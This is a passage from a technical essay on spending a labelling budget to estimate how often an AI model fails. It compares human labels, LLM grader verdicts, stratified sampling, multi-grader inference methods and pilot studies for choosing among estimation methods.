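When failures are rarer, a larger share of the flags are false, so r² falls and the grader does little to improve an estimate from a random labelled sample. The flagged outputs are still a small fraction of the traffic and contain 90% of the failures, and stratification depends on that concentration. However, I would not rely on the 74% figure.

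At a failure rate of 0.5%, the $5,000 would pay for about 610 labels on unflagged items, and 73% of the time none of them would reveal a failure the grader missed. The estimate would therefore usually be slightly low and occasionally far too high.

The grader's confidence scores, or a second grader's verdicts, can help find the failures that the grader missed. Suppose they identify a borderline 5% of outputs that the first grader passed but that contain four-fifths of the missed failures. Making these outputs a third stratum reduces the standard error from 0.24 to 0.19 points for the same money.

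Labelling by verdict also finds many more failures for developers to study and fix. The 890 labels would confirm about 118 failures, compared with 20 in 1,000 random labels. In medicine, *Two-Phase Sampling for Simultaneous Prevalence Estimation and Case Detection* (2004) warns that two-phase designs don't always estimate prevalence more efficiently, but argues that they can still be worthwhile if researchers also need to find cases for a later study or for treatment.

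### Why this can save more than half the labels

Under the plan above, each label is worth about four labels without a grader, even after paying for the verdicts, so 890 labels are worth 3,500. But the grader is less accurate than the model, so the limit of two should apply.

The proof that 1/(1 − r²) caps the value of a label assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample of all outputs. Using the grader's verdicts to choose which outputs to label breaks this assumption, so the cap no longer applies, even though the correlation is unchanged and r² is still below 0.5.

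Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern uniform sampling, and point out that the limit still holds within each stratum. It does hold here, but it has no practical effect because all the verdicts within a stratum are the same. Correcting them saves nothing, and the whole saving comes from labelling the strata at different rates.

They did test stratification, using MMLU's 57 subjects as the strata, but measured only what the judge added to ordinary stratified sampling. The best possible saving exceeded a factor of two in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4, and in one when Llama 3.1 405B was the judge. Each subject mixes right and wrong answers, which verdicts would partly separate, so the test provides little evidence about strata based on verdicts.

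Kim also considers varying the labelling rate and finds much smaller savings, at most 12.9% of the human ratings. In one example, a model predicts human ratings well in one half of the items (r² of 0.8) and poorly in the other (0.3). The best plan takes 33 human ratings from the first half and 61 from the second, a total of 94, compared with about 101 at a single rate. Kim's formula assumes that human ratings vary equally in both halves, so the best rates differ by less than a factor of two, but strata based on verdicts differ mainly in how much the labels vary.

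### Labelling where the grader is likely to be wrong

Angelopoulos and colleagues generalise the idea by giving each output its own labelling probability. The best probability is proportional to the square root of the grader's expected squared error on that output, up to a maximum of 1. To keep the estimate unbiased, they divide each correction by the output's labelling probability. If the evaluator knows only the verdict and has rescaled it as above, the square root is S, and the rule becomes Neyman allocation between flagged and unflagged outputs.

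They tested it by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in Chatbot Arena, a collection of head-to-head chatbot comparisons. The expensive rating was the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one came from a small model trained to predict that majority. With settings taken from comparisons between other models, the method reached a typical error of 5 percentage points with about 40% of the budget that expensive ratings alone required.

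That figure is probably too optimistic for an evaluator who pays human raters, because both raters were models and the cheap one had been trained to imitate the expensive one. When the researchers instead used 200 expensive ratings to learn the settings, the differences in error were smaller, though still consistent.

On a question-answering task with human labels, varying the labelling probability across items was little better than using the best single rate. The grader's estimates of its own uncertainty limited the gain. A version of the method that used the grader's true errors often did much better, so an evaluator should check that confidence scores predict mistakes before using them to set labelling probabilities.

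### The cost of calibrating on separate outputs

The evaluator could also use human labels to measure the grader's error rates on a separate set of outputs, then correct the flag rate with the formula for imperfect labels. This is usually a poor use of labels, though it may seem to save them because she may already have outputs that she knows are good.

Suppose she uses 500 known-good outputs to measure the false-flag rate. The grader flags about 15 of them (3%), so the measured rate has a standard error of √(0.03 × 0.97/500), or 0.76 points. The correction multiplies this by 0.98/0.87, because good outputs make up 98% of traffic and the grader's detection and false-flag rates differ by 0.87. The estimated failure rate therefore has a standard error of 0.86 points, even if she knows the detection rate exactly and has unlimited grader verdicts. Labelling 500 random outputs without the grader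 would give a standard error of 0.63 points.

| Use of 500 human labels | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Known-good outputs, to measure the false-flag rate | 0.86 |
| Random outputs, without the grader | 0.63 |
| Random outputs, to correct unlimited verdicts | 0.51 |
| Outputs chosen by verdict, with unlimited verdicts | 0.30 |

Known-good outputs help evaluate the grader but not estimate how often the model fails, while random outputs help with both. Labels on flagged outputs are even more useful because they directly measure what share of the flags are real failures.

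Choi and colleagues analyse the separate-calibration design and find that it rarely saves human labels. They had eight models check each other's answers to MMLU-Pro, which gave 56 pairs of checker and checked model. Using the checker saved labels in only six pairs. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that includes images, it saved none in any pair.

A grader's accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would save human labels. GPT-5.5 was 89% accurate when checking Llama 3.1 8B, and direct labelling would have needed 1.45 times as many labels as calibrating the grader. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate when checking GPT-5.5, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as direct labelling.

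They also work out how much a human label must cost before the saving covers the price of the verdicts. For the six successful pairs, this break-even price ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. For the other pairs, no label price was high enough. These figures leave out the cost of finding known failures, which would take about 50 random labels per failure in the running example.

By Choi and colleagues' formula, the running example's grader would need about twice as many human labels as direct labelling, so it would never save money. But if humans label a random sample of the graded outputs instead, the same grader saves money once a label costs more than about $0.50. Their conclusion is therefore a good reason to avoid separate calibration, but not to avoid graders.

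Separate calibration also assumes that the grader has the same error rate on the calibration outputs as on the traffic. The rates may differ, for example if known-good outputs are unusually easy to judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that evaluation can become biased when a grader performs unevenly across outputs, and offers a version of its method that lets the error rates vary.

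### Reusing labels from an earlier model

An evaluator who tests many models will want to calibrate the grader once and reuse the result. Landesberg and Narayan show that when P systems share one calibration, the best fraction of outputs to label grows by a factor of √P, because the cost of the labels is spread over more evaluations. In their benchmark, this fraction would rise from 17% for one system to about 38% for five.

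The saving disappears if the calibration doesn't carry over to the model being evaluated. In a test on programming problems, GPT-4o mini was calibrated as a judge on code written by GPT-4o, using unit tests as the reference. The calibration held for two other versions of GPT-4o with different prompts. But when GPT-4o mini judged its own code, the calibrated scores overstated the pass rate by 6.5 percentage points, an error more than three times the size of a 2% failure rate.

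Reusing old labels for planning is much safer. The evaluator can take r², the strata's standard deviations and the weight b from an earlier model, as Angelopoulos and colleagues did with their settings, and buy new labels on the current model's outputs. If the old values are wrong, she will label at inefficient rates and lose some precision, but the new labels will still remove the grader's bias.

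## Dividing the budget among several graders

To decide how many verdicts to buy from one grader, an evaluator needs to know its price and its correlation with the human label. If she adds a second grader for the same outputs, she also needs to know how strongly the two graders' verdicts correlate with each other.

### A second grader that repeats the first one's errors

Suppose a second grader has the same price and error rates as the one in the running example. Let r be the correlation of either grader's verdict with the human label, and q the correlation between the two verdicts. Since the graders are equally good, the best weighted sum gives them equal weight, and it predicts a share

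R² = 2r²/(1 + q)

of the label's variance. The one-grader formulas still hold if R² replaces r² and the price of both verdicts replaces the price of one. With $5,000 and labels placed at random among the graded outputs, the results are:

| Second grader | q | R² | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Repeats 90% of the first one's errors | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Errors have a correlation of 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
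| Makes independent errors | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

The near copy adds so little information that paying for it makes the estimate slightly worse. All three candidates for the second grader have the same accuracy, variance and price, so a pilot that tested each one on a separate sample would give no basis for choosing between them.

Adding more graders has the same problem. With k equally good graders, R² is kr²/(1 + (k − 1)q), which cannot exceed r²/q. At an error correlation of 0.39, that limit is 0.56. Nine such graders would reach an R² of 0.52 but cost $0.45 per output, and the standard error would be 0.40 points, higher than with one grader.

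### How far language models share their errors

The average error correlation of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their judgments were scored against the majority view of 100 people. If k graders' errors have an average correlation φ, their average is as precise as that of k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent graders. For Kohli's nine models, this comes to 2.2 independent graders. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time.

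Some of these shared errors may come from doubtful labels, because a wrong label makes every correct grader look wrong. But on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine graders were still worth only 2.7 independent ones. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same kind of task with 32 models and got between 2.0 and 2.2.

Graders from different companies can still share many errors. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that models from the same company share more errors, but so do accurate models from different companies. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer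 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows when diversity matters. If two graders wrongly flag good outputs at rates p₁ and p₂, and these errors have correlation ρ, they both flag the same good output at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Their tests used classifiers that read the models' internal activations on true and false claims. Pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another type of classifier. The classifiers made many errors, so the first term was large. For graders with a 3% false-alarm rate, the first term is only 0.09%, and the same drop in ρ would cut shared false alarms by about a quarter. Diversity therefore helps more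 when the graders are already accurate.

Pairwise correlations can understate how often all models fail on the same problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models the same maths problems, and 5.2% of the problems defeated all 67. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. Chen's models were answering questions rather than grading, but a problem that no model can solve is probably also hard for models to grade.

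A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. An evaluator with human labels can do better than a majority vote by using the labels to decide how much weight to give each grader.

Choosing judges only by their individual accuracy is a poor way to form the panel. Li and colleagues checked every panel of five or seven judges and always found one that was more accurate and more diverse than the panel of the most accurate judges. To improve that panel, it was enough to replace at most two strong but redundant judges with ones ranked 15th or lower, although this raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

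### Buying combinations of readings

*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extends the one-grader correction to any number of graders. Its method, MultiPPI, treats each combination of human labels and grader verdicts as a separate option for spending the budget. With human labels and two graders available, the evaluator might collect a human label and both graders' verdicts on some outputs, only the two verdicts on others, and only the cheaper grader's verdict on the rest.

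Let I be a combination, c its price and n the number of outputs on which she buys it. She gives each reading in the combination a weight, and λ is the list of those weights. The estimate is

estimate = Σ λ · (average readings in the combination)

where the sum is over combinations. For the estimate to be unbiased whatever the graders' biases, the weights on the human label must add up to 1 across combinations, and the weights on each grader must add up to 0. The one-grader correction works this way too, since it adds a multiple of the grader's average on one set of outputs and subtracts the same multiple on another.

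To find the variance, the evaluator needs the *covariance matrix* C. This is a table with each reading's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of readings elsewhere. If C_I is the part of the table for combination I, its weighted reading has variance

S² = λᵀC_Iλ

which means multiplying each entry by the weights of its two readings and adding up. Each combination uses separate outputs, so the variance of the estimate is Σ S²/n. For fixed weights this is Neyman's problem once more, with S in place of a stratum's WS. The best n is proportional to S/√c, and the variance becomes

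V = (Σ S√c)²/B

The evaluator then chooses the weights that minimise Σ S√c while satisfying the two rules for unbiasedness. This is a *second-order cone programme*, which standard software solves quickly. A combination whose weights are all zero gets no money, so the solution also determines which graders to drop. Neyman's formula alone can't do that, because it takes the weights as given.

If the number of human labels is fixed separately from the grader budget, the problem becomes a *semidefinite programme*, which is also standard but takes more computing. The number of combinations roughly doubles with each extra grader. Cowen-Breen and colleagues tried allowing only each grader alone, all the graders together, and all the graders with the label. They got similar results but have no proof that this restriction always works.

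### A known matrix and an estimated one

If C is known, MultiPPI is *minimax optimal*. This means that any other way of spending the budget, combined with any other formula for the estimate, including biased and nonlinear ones, has a mean squared error at least as large as MultiPPI's for some distribution of readings with covariance matrix C.

That guarantee concerns the worst distribution, and an evaluator may know more about hers. Cowen-Breen and colleagues point out that adding nonlinear functions of the readings can lower the variance. For yes-or-no graders, an obvious choice is a function that equals 1 when both graders flag an output and 0 otherwise, which needs no further grading once she has both verdicts. In the running example, if the graders make independent errors, adding this function raises R² from 0.49 to 0.77 and lowers the standard error from 0.36 to 0.27 percentage points.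 An output flagged by both graders has actually failed 95% of the time, compared with only 6% for an output flagged by just one, and a weighted sum of the two readings can't fully reflect that difference. If the graders' errors have a correlation of 0.39, the standard error falls only from 0.38 to 0.36 points.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate C. If she does so from separate data, errors in the matrix waste money but don't bias the estimate. Cowen-Breen and colleagues bound the loss. Let δ be the distance between the estimated and true matrices, found by squaring the error in each entry, adding up and taking the square root. Let γ be the smallest eigenvalue of C, which is the variance of the least variable weighted sum of the readings when the squared weights add up to 1. If δ is at most γ/2, then

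mean squared error ≤ V + 4 × V(labels) × δ/γ

where V(labels) is the variance of the best plain average of human labels that the budget could buy.

Dividing by γ makes the bound weak when two graders are nearly identical, because the difference between their verdicts then hardly varies and γ is small. In the running example, γ is 0.011 with one grader and 0.003 after adding the near copy. The bound is very conservative even with one grader, since the evaluator would need roughly 200,000 labelled outputs to estimate the matrix well enough for the bound to guarantee any improvement over labels alone. It is therefore more useful as a warning against near copies than as a guide to pilot size.

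### Three experiments

Cowen-Breen and colleagues tested the method with 250 fully labelled items and a separate budget for more grader verdicts. They estimated the matrix from those items, using a technique that pulls noisy estimates towards a simpler matrix, and then reused the items in the final estimate. They repeated each experiment 500,000 times.

The first experiment reused the Chatbot Arena comparison of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, this time with human preferences as the reference. The graders were Gemini 2.5 Flash and the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro, used without its reasoning mode. Among the simpler methods, correcting with Flash alone was best on small budgets and correcting with both graders on large ones. Correcting with Pro alone was never best, because Pro's verdicts correlated with human preferences no better than Flash's did.

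The second used ProcessBench, a set of worked maths solutions, to estimate the share that were correct. All four graders were Gemini 2.5 Pro, stopped after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words of reasoning. A 500-word run also provides the shorter versions at little extra cost, so using several graders together cost less than running each separately. MultiPPI relied on the 125-word grader when the budget was small. With a larger budget, it moved to a cascade, in which cheaper verdicts on many solutions helped to estimate the average of more expensive ones.

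The third experiment checked biographies that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote of 524 computer scientists against known facts. Each grader was a debate of one or two rounds among one to three copies of the cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The reference label was the majority of five verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so this experiment is weaker evidence about estimating human judgments.

In all three, MultiPPI had a lower mean squared error at every budget tested than labels alone, any single grader, or all the graders together.

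The change of best grader as the budget grows follows from the one-grader formula. With m human labels and verdicts on n further outputs, the variance is

(s²/m) × (1 − R² × n/(m + n))

where s² is the variance of a label. When n is small, each dollar reduces the variance in proportion to R²/c, so the grader with the most R² per dollar wins. When n is very large, n/(m + n) is close to 1 and only R² matters. Suppose the evaluator has 250 labels and can choose between the usual $0.05 grader, with an R² of 0.33, and a $0.50 grader with an R² of 0.57. The cheaper one is better until she has about $140 to spend on verdicts. Cowen-Breen and colleagues prove the general result for small budgets, where all the grader money should go to the single combination with the best ratio.

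Longer reasoning made the ProcessBench grader more accurate, with most of the improvement coming in the first 500 words, but did not generally make it less biased. In a comparison of reasoning limits from 50 to 3,000 words, the bias grew. A grader can correlate better with the labels and still be consistently biased, so an evaluator who pays for more reasoning still needs human labels to correct the result.

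In the biography experiment, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 94% of the time at large budgets, because the method fitted its weights to the same 250 items it used in the estimate. This shortfall disappeared when the number of labels grew with the budget. With only ten labelled items, MultiPPI still had the lowest error, but every method's intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

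### Choosing graders for each output

MultiPPI uses one plan for the whole sample and assigns readings to outputs at random. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) instead choose the graders and set the probability of a human label separately for each output.

Their method first predicts how far each combination of graders will be from the label on a given output, using features that cost almost nothing, such as the length of the text. Call this typical error u. The probability π of buying a human label is proportional to u, up to a maximum of 1, as in the one-grader method of Angelopoulos and colleagues. For each output, the method then chooses the combination that minimises

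u²(1/π − 1)/n + μ(c + c_Hπ)

where n is the number of outputs, c the price of the combination and c_H the price of a label. The first term is the output's contribution to the variance, and the second is its expected cost multiplied by μ, the reduction in variance that a dollar has to buy. The evaluator adjusts μ until the whole plan fits her budget.

Brawand and colleagues compared methods in 47 combinations of dataset, prices and budget, each with two predictors of different cost. Their method's confidence intervals were on average 20% narrower than those from labels alone, and they contained the true value 91% of the time against a target of 90%. With only the more expensive predictor, the same method's intervals were still 15% narrower than those from labels alone, so most of the gain didn't require both predictors.

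Only one of the four datasets used language models as graders. Two Nemotron models checked AI-written summaries of hospital laboratory results, and the researchers had created the errors by altering the records. The method sent every summary to the cheaper model at the smallest budget and 11% of them at the largest. At the main prices the researchers studied, its intervals were 17% narrower than those of the better single-grader alternative at a middle budget, but no narrower at the largest. Choosing graders for each item helps most when neither grader is clearly better value for its price.

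Brawand and colleagues calculated these gains without charging the budget for the labelled data the method needs to learn its predictions of u. In the hospital experiment, the calibration set held about 765 labelled records, while the budgets covered between 48 and 216 labels. The method therefore makes more sense for repeated monitoring, where one calibration can serve many estimates, than for a single evaluation.

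A second grader's verdicts can also be used to choose which outputs to label. In the running example, with an error correlation of 0.39, sampling by the number of flags lowers the standard error from 0.24 points with one grader to 0.21 with two. Sending the second grader only the outputs that the first did not flag saves money and keeps the standard error at 0.21, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from failures that the first grader missed. If the second grader saw only the flagged outputs, the standard error would be 0.23.

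### What the pilot has to estimate

Dividing labels among k strata requires k standard deviations, while dividing a budget among graders requires a covariance matrix. For k measurements, counting the human label as one, the matrix has k(k + 1)/2 different entries. That is 3 entries for one grader, 6 for two, 15 for the four in the ProcessBench experiment, and 55 for the nine in Kohli's panel.

The evaluator needs human labels to estimate only k of these entries, namely the label's own variance and its covariance with each grader. With nine graders, that is ten entries. She can estimate the others from the graders' verdicts on unlabelled outputs, at a few cents per verdict. If she combines estimates from different samples, she should check that the resulting matrix has no negative eigenvalues, since a covariance matrix can't have any.

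The entries that depend on human labels are the hardest to estimate when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 2%, a pilot of 250 labels would contain about five failures. A grader that catches 90% of failures would catch all five 59% of the time, so several graders might look equally good at detection. Software would still return precise-looking weights, but they would be based partly on chance. Kohli found that weights based on estimated error correlations were unstable. They did better than a majority vote on one task and worse on another, even with hundreds of labelled items.

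A single grader is usually safer when the pilot contains only a few failures, when the candidate graders make mostly the same mistakes, or when the grader budget is small compared with the number of labels. Brawand and colleagues also recommend considering one predictor when calibration data are scarce. Using one grader loses little precision, since adding a second with typical error correlation lowers the standard error only from 0.39 to 0.38 points when the outputs to label are chosen at random.

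If she still wants two graders of similar quality, she can add their flags and treat the total as one grader's score. The matrix then has three entries, as it would for one grader, and she loses nothing if the two are equally good. This avoids estimating a separate weight for each grader, but she must still check whether the total predicts the labels well enough to justify paying for both.

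## How large a pilot must be to pick the best method

A pilot is simpler when the methods are competing, because it only has to identify the one with the lowest product of cost and variance, which should then get the whole main phase. A few dozen readings from each method are often enough for graded scores, but when failures are rare, the pilot can cost more than the evaluation itself.

### The error in an estimated variance

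Let a method's readings have mean μ and variance σ², and write E for a long-run average. The variance estimated from m pilot readings is roughly the average of m squared deviations, (X − μ)². Each of these averages σ², but they also scatter, and their own variance is

E(X − μ)⁴ − σ⁴ = (κ − 1)σ⁴, where κ = E(X − μ)⁴/σ⁴

The number κ is the *kurtosis*, which is high when most of the variance comes from a few extreme readings. It is 1.8 for readings spread evenly over a range, 3 for normally distributed readings and 9 for exponentially distributed ones.

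Averaging m squared deviations divides their variance by m, so the estimated variance has a standard error of σ²√((κ − 1)/m). A small change in a logarithm equals the proportional change in the number itself, which gives

standard error of ln(estimated variance) ≈ √((κ − 1)/m)

*Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation* (2014) gives this result for large samples of any readings with finite kurtosis, following Box and Andersen (1955). With 20 normal readings, the error is about 32%.

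The textbook tests for comparing variances assume normal readings. *asympTest* (2009), which describes a statistics package, warns that if this assumption fails, the tests stay wrong even in large samples, because the true sampling variance is (κ − 1)/2 times the assumed one, where κ is the kurtosis of the readings. For readings that are 1 with probability 2% and 0 otherwise, κ is 48, so a textbook test would understate the standard error almost fivefold.

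### Readings needed to rank two methods

Suppose the worse method's cost-variance product is R times the better one's. Prices add no error, so the estimated log ratio of the products centres on ln R, with a standard error of √((κ₁ + κ₂ − 2)/m) after m readings from each method. The pilot picks the wrong method if the estimate falls below zero. For a roughly normal estimate, the chance of that is 5% when ln R is 1.645 standard errors. Solving for m gives

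m = 2.7(κ₁ + κ₂ − 2)/(ln R)²

For normal readings, this is 10.8/(ln R)².

When most readings are zero, let q be the share that are not. If the non-zero readings all have about the same size v, the variance is roughly qv² and the fourth moment is roughly qv⁴, so κ − 1 is about 1/q. If q is the same for both methods, each needs 5.4/(ln R)² non-zero readings, regardless of how many zeros there are.

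| R | Normal readings per method | Failures per method | Prompts per method if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 11 | 1,100 |
| 1.5 | 66 | 33 | 3,300 |
| 1.2 | 326 | 163 | 16,300 |

The approximation slightly underestimates the number of readings needed in small samples. An exact calculation for normal readings and R = 2 gives 25 instead of 23. Comparing more methods also takes more readings from each. If there are five methods and the best has to beat each of the others by a factor of R, 95% reliability could take up to 1.9 times as many.

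When some methods use more of the budget per reading than others, taking the same number of readings from each is not always the most efficient way to compare them. Comparing two variances requires data on both, so Neyman's formula applies, and the best number of pilot readings m for each method is proportional to √((κ − 1)/c), where κ is the kurtosis of the method's readings and c is the budget used per reading.

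### When failures are rare

At a failure rate of 1%, it takes 3,300 prompts to find 33 failures. Plain labels on that many prompts would estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 0.17 percentage points, and the evaluator would also have collected 3,300 readings from the other method. Most of the estimation would therefore be done before she knew which method to use.

In the running example, the whole budget is enough to observe about 20 failures. Detecting even a twofold difference between two methods that cost $5 a reading would take about 560 readings from each, or $5,600 in total.

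Unbiased yes-or-no methods have equal variances, so the evaluator would need such a pilot only if failures can count for different amounts, as they do after reweighting. Unequal weights make the comparison even harder. The earlier design that drew half its sample from risky requests has a variance about 8% below that of plain random sampling. About 6% of its readings are non-zero, which would suggest a κ − 1 of about 17, but the true figure is 154. Nearly all the variance comes from failures on routine requests, which make up only 0.5% of the readings but count as 1.8 each, compared with 0.2 for failures on risky requests. Confirming with 95% reliability that this design beats plain sampling would take about 75,000 readings from each.

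A pilot can also look precise when its estimates are badly wrong. This can happen if the earlier sampler is used on a model that fails on two kinds of request, each 1% of traffic. The sampler draws the first kind half the time and the second kind 1% of the time, so a failure of the first kind counts as 0.02 and a failure of the second kind counts as 1. A pilot of 50 readings has a 60% chance of including no requests of the second kind. The evaluator would then estimate a failure rate of about 1%, half the true rate, and a variance of about 0.0001, when the true variance is 0.0098. She would conclude that the sampler is about 200 times better than plain sampling, when it is only twice as good.

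*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) describes the general problem that a poorly chosen sampler may find many failures, all with moderate weights, before it reaches the region where most failures occur in deployment. Until then, the estimate may be far too low even though the sample variance looks well behaved.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that a stopping rule based on the estimated variance is likely to stop too early. For a given tolerance, it will probably stop by a sample size that does not depend on how hard the problem is. Estimating the kurtosis from the same pilot would not help, because the pilot has missed the readings that would reveal a high kurtosis.

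### What a wrong pick costs

So far the standard has been 95% reliability, which may be stricter than the evaluator needs. If two methods are almost equally good, she will often pick the wrong one and lose almost nothing. A wrong pick multiplies the variance of the main phase by R, so the expected proportional loss is

(R − 1) × chance of a wrong pick

For 20 normal readings from each method, the loss is modest at every value of R:

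| R | Chance of a wrong pick | Extra variance if wrong | Expected extra variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 42% | 10% | 4% |
| 1.2 | 35% | 20% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 7% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 1% | 200% | 2% |

The maximum is about a tenth, near R = 1.5. A pilot of 20 is far too small to rank such methods reliably, but it is enough to avoid a large mistake.

Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, argue for choosing the sample size that minimises the cost of sampling plus the expected cost of a wrong choice. Most procedures for picking the best of several options instead fix either the reliability or the budget in advance. In one of their examples, the sample size with the lowest total cost leaves a 39% chance of picking the wrong option when the options differ by a fiftieth of a standard deviation. Requiring 95% reliability there would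 make sense only if observations cost less than a thousandth as much.

They work with averages, and show that the expected loss from choosing by a normally distributed estimate is never more than 0.17 of its standard error. The worst case is a true gap of 0.75 standard errors, where the chance of a wrong pick is 23%. Applied to log variances, this gives a worst-case loss of about

0.17 × √((κ₁ + κ₂ − 2)/m)

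For 20 normal readings that is 8%, slightly below the exact figure because R − 1 is larger than ln R.

The evaluator can now choose the pilot size by adding the cost of the pilot itself. Suppose the budget covers N readings at the same price from either method. Counting every pilot reading from the losing method as wasted, the total loss for normal readings is at most about

m/N + 0.34/√m

which is smallest when m = (0.17N)^(2/3). With 1,000 readings to spend, she should take about 31 from each method in the pilot, for a worst-case loss of 9%. With 10,000, she should take about 142 from each, for a loss of 4%. The first term overstates the waste, since readings from the losing method still add some precision, so a somewhat larger pilot does no harm.

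None of this carries over to rare failures. Suppose a model fails on 2% of requests, and only in long conversations. Plan A labels random conversations. Plan B samples long conversations at a fifth of their natural rate, perhaps because raters dislike them, and counts each failure as 5. Both plans are unbiased, and we assume they cost the same per reading. Plan B's readings are non-zero only 0.4% of the time and have a variance of 0.0996, so R is about 5.

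In a pilot of 20 readings from each plan, plan B has a 92% chance of showing no failures, which would make its estimated variance zero. Plan A has a 67% chance of showing none. If the evaluator picks the plan with the lower estimated variance and tosses a coin when they tie, she will choose plan B 61% of the time. Plan B is the worse plan, so she would do better to toss a coin without running the pilot. The expected extra variance from the pilot's choice is about 250%.

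With normal readings, a large R makes a mistake less likely because the difference between the plans is easy to see. Here a larger R makes the mistake both more likely and more serious. Two unbiased plans have the same average, so if one gives larger non-zero readings, it must give fewer of them. The noisier plan is therefore more likely to return only zeros in the pilot and appear to have no variance.

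The formula for m fails here too. It gives about 300 readings from each plan, but with that many, plan B would show no failures 30% of the time. She needs about 750 from each plan to lower that chance to 5%, and plan B would then produce three failures on average. The pilot should be large enough that every method produces at least three failures on average, however large a difference she hopes to find.

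### Choosing the method one reading at a time

An evaluator who runs a single pilot decides only once, but she could instead look at the data after every reading and decide again. In the example from Chick and colleagues, the best fixed sample was 207 observations. Deciding after each observation whether to continue reduced the average sample to 119 and cut the expected total cost by more than half.

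Neufeld and colleagues developed a sequential procedure for choosing among rival estimation methods. They treat the choice as a *multi-armed bandit*, the standard problem of a gambler who has to find the best-paying slot machine while playing. Each method corresponds to a machine, and taking a reading from a noisy method corresponds to playing a machine that pays poorly.

Let V be a method's variance, V* the lowest variance on offer and T the number of readings that a method receives out of n. With equal prices, and a plain average of all the readings as the estimate, their central result is

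mean squared error − V*/n = (1/n²) × Σ E[T](V − V*)

where the sum is over methods. The left side is the price of not knowing the best method at the start. Multiplied by n², it is what they call the *regret*.

The proof starts from the error of the average, which is the sum of all the readings' errors divided by n. Squaring this sum gives a squared term for each method and cross terms between methods. The evaluator may use past results to choose the next method, but the next reading's error still averages zero whatever she has seen, so the cross terms average zero too. By Wald's second identity, the average square of one method's summed errors is V × E[T]. Adding these over all methods, dividing by n² and subtracting V*/n gives the formula.

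For example, suppose two methods have variances of 1 and 9, and the evaluator takes 20 pilot readings from each before spending the other 360 on the better one. In a plain average of all 400 readings, the noisier method's 20 readings add 20 × 8/400² = 0.001 to the best possible variance of 0.0025, an increase of 40%. Inverse-variance weighting would reduce that increase to 5%, so most of it comes from weighting the readings equally rather than from running the pilot.

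The formula also lets the evaluator use any good bandit algorithm as an allocation rule. All the methods have the same mean, so the one with the lowest variance also has the lowest average squared reading. If the evaluator uses the negative square of each reading as the reward, the algorithm will gradually concentrate on the least noisy method. UCB1, for example, picks the method with the highest sum of average reward and a bonus, which is larger for methods it has tried less often. *Thompson sampling* picks each method with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best, given the readings so far.

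#### How much a sequential rule must still waste

With these algorithms, the number of readings from each inferior method grows only as log n. Neufeld and colleagues also prove that no rule can do fundamentally better. Any rule that works across all sets of variances must keep taking readings from methods that look worse, because they may look worse only because of unlucky early readings. The number of these extra readings must grow at least in proportion to log n, with a larger constant when the inferior method is hard to distinguish from one with a variance below V*.

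That result holds for fixed variances as the budget grows. If the variances are instead the worst possible for each budget, the excess error shrinks as n^(−3/2), up to logarithmic factors. Masoumian, Kiyani and Yassaee (2021), in *Sequential Estimation under Multiple Resources*, reach the same rate for normally distributed measurements with a different algorithm, and prove a lower bound that matches it up to a logarithmic factor.

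Since the variance shrinks as 1/n, where n is the budget, the worst-case proportional loss with sequential choice shrinks as 1/√n. With a single pilot of the best size, it shrinks only as 1/∛n. A budget 100 times larger would therefore divide the loss by about 10 with sequential choice and by less than 5 with one pilot.

*On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) compares the two approaches for two options with normally distributed rewards. It finds no reasonable way to fix the length of the pilot in advance if the gap between the options is unknown. Continuing the pilot until the difference is clear and then committing works much better, but in the long run it still loses twice as much as choosing afresh at every step. The factor of two may not hold for squared readings, which are not normally distributed. Committing is still likely to do worse, because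 an evaluator who has committed can't respond when later readings turn out noisier than expected.

#### Unequal prices

When prices differ, the best method has the lowest price times variance, and the squared-reading shortcut fails. Suppose the mean is 10, one method costs $1 and has a variance of 4, and another costs $2 and has a variance of 1. The second is better because its price times variance is 2, compared with 4 for the first. But price times the average squared reading is 104 for the first and 202 for the second, so the algorithm would wrongly choose the first.

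Neufeld and colleagues avoid this by taking readings in pairs. If X and X′ are two readings from one method and D and D′ are their costs, the reward is

−¼(D + D′)(X − X′)²

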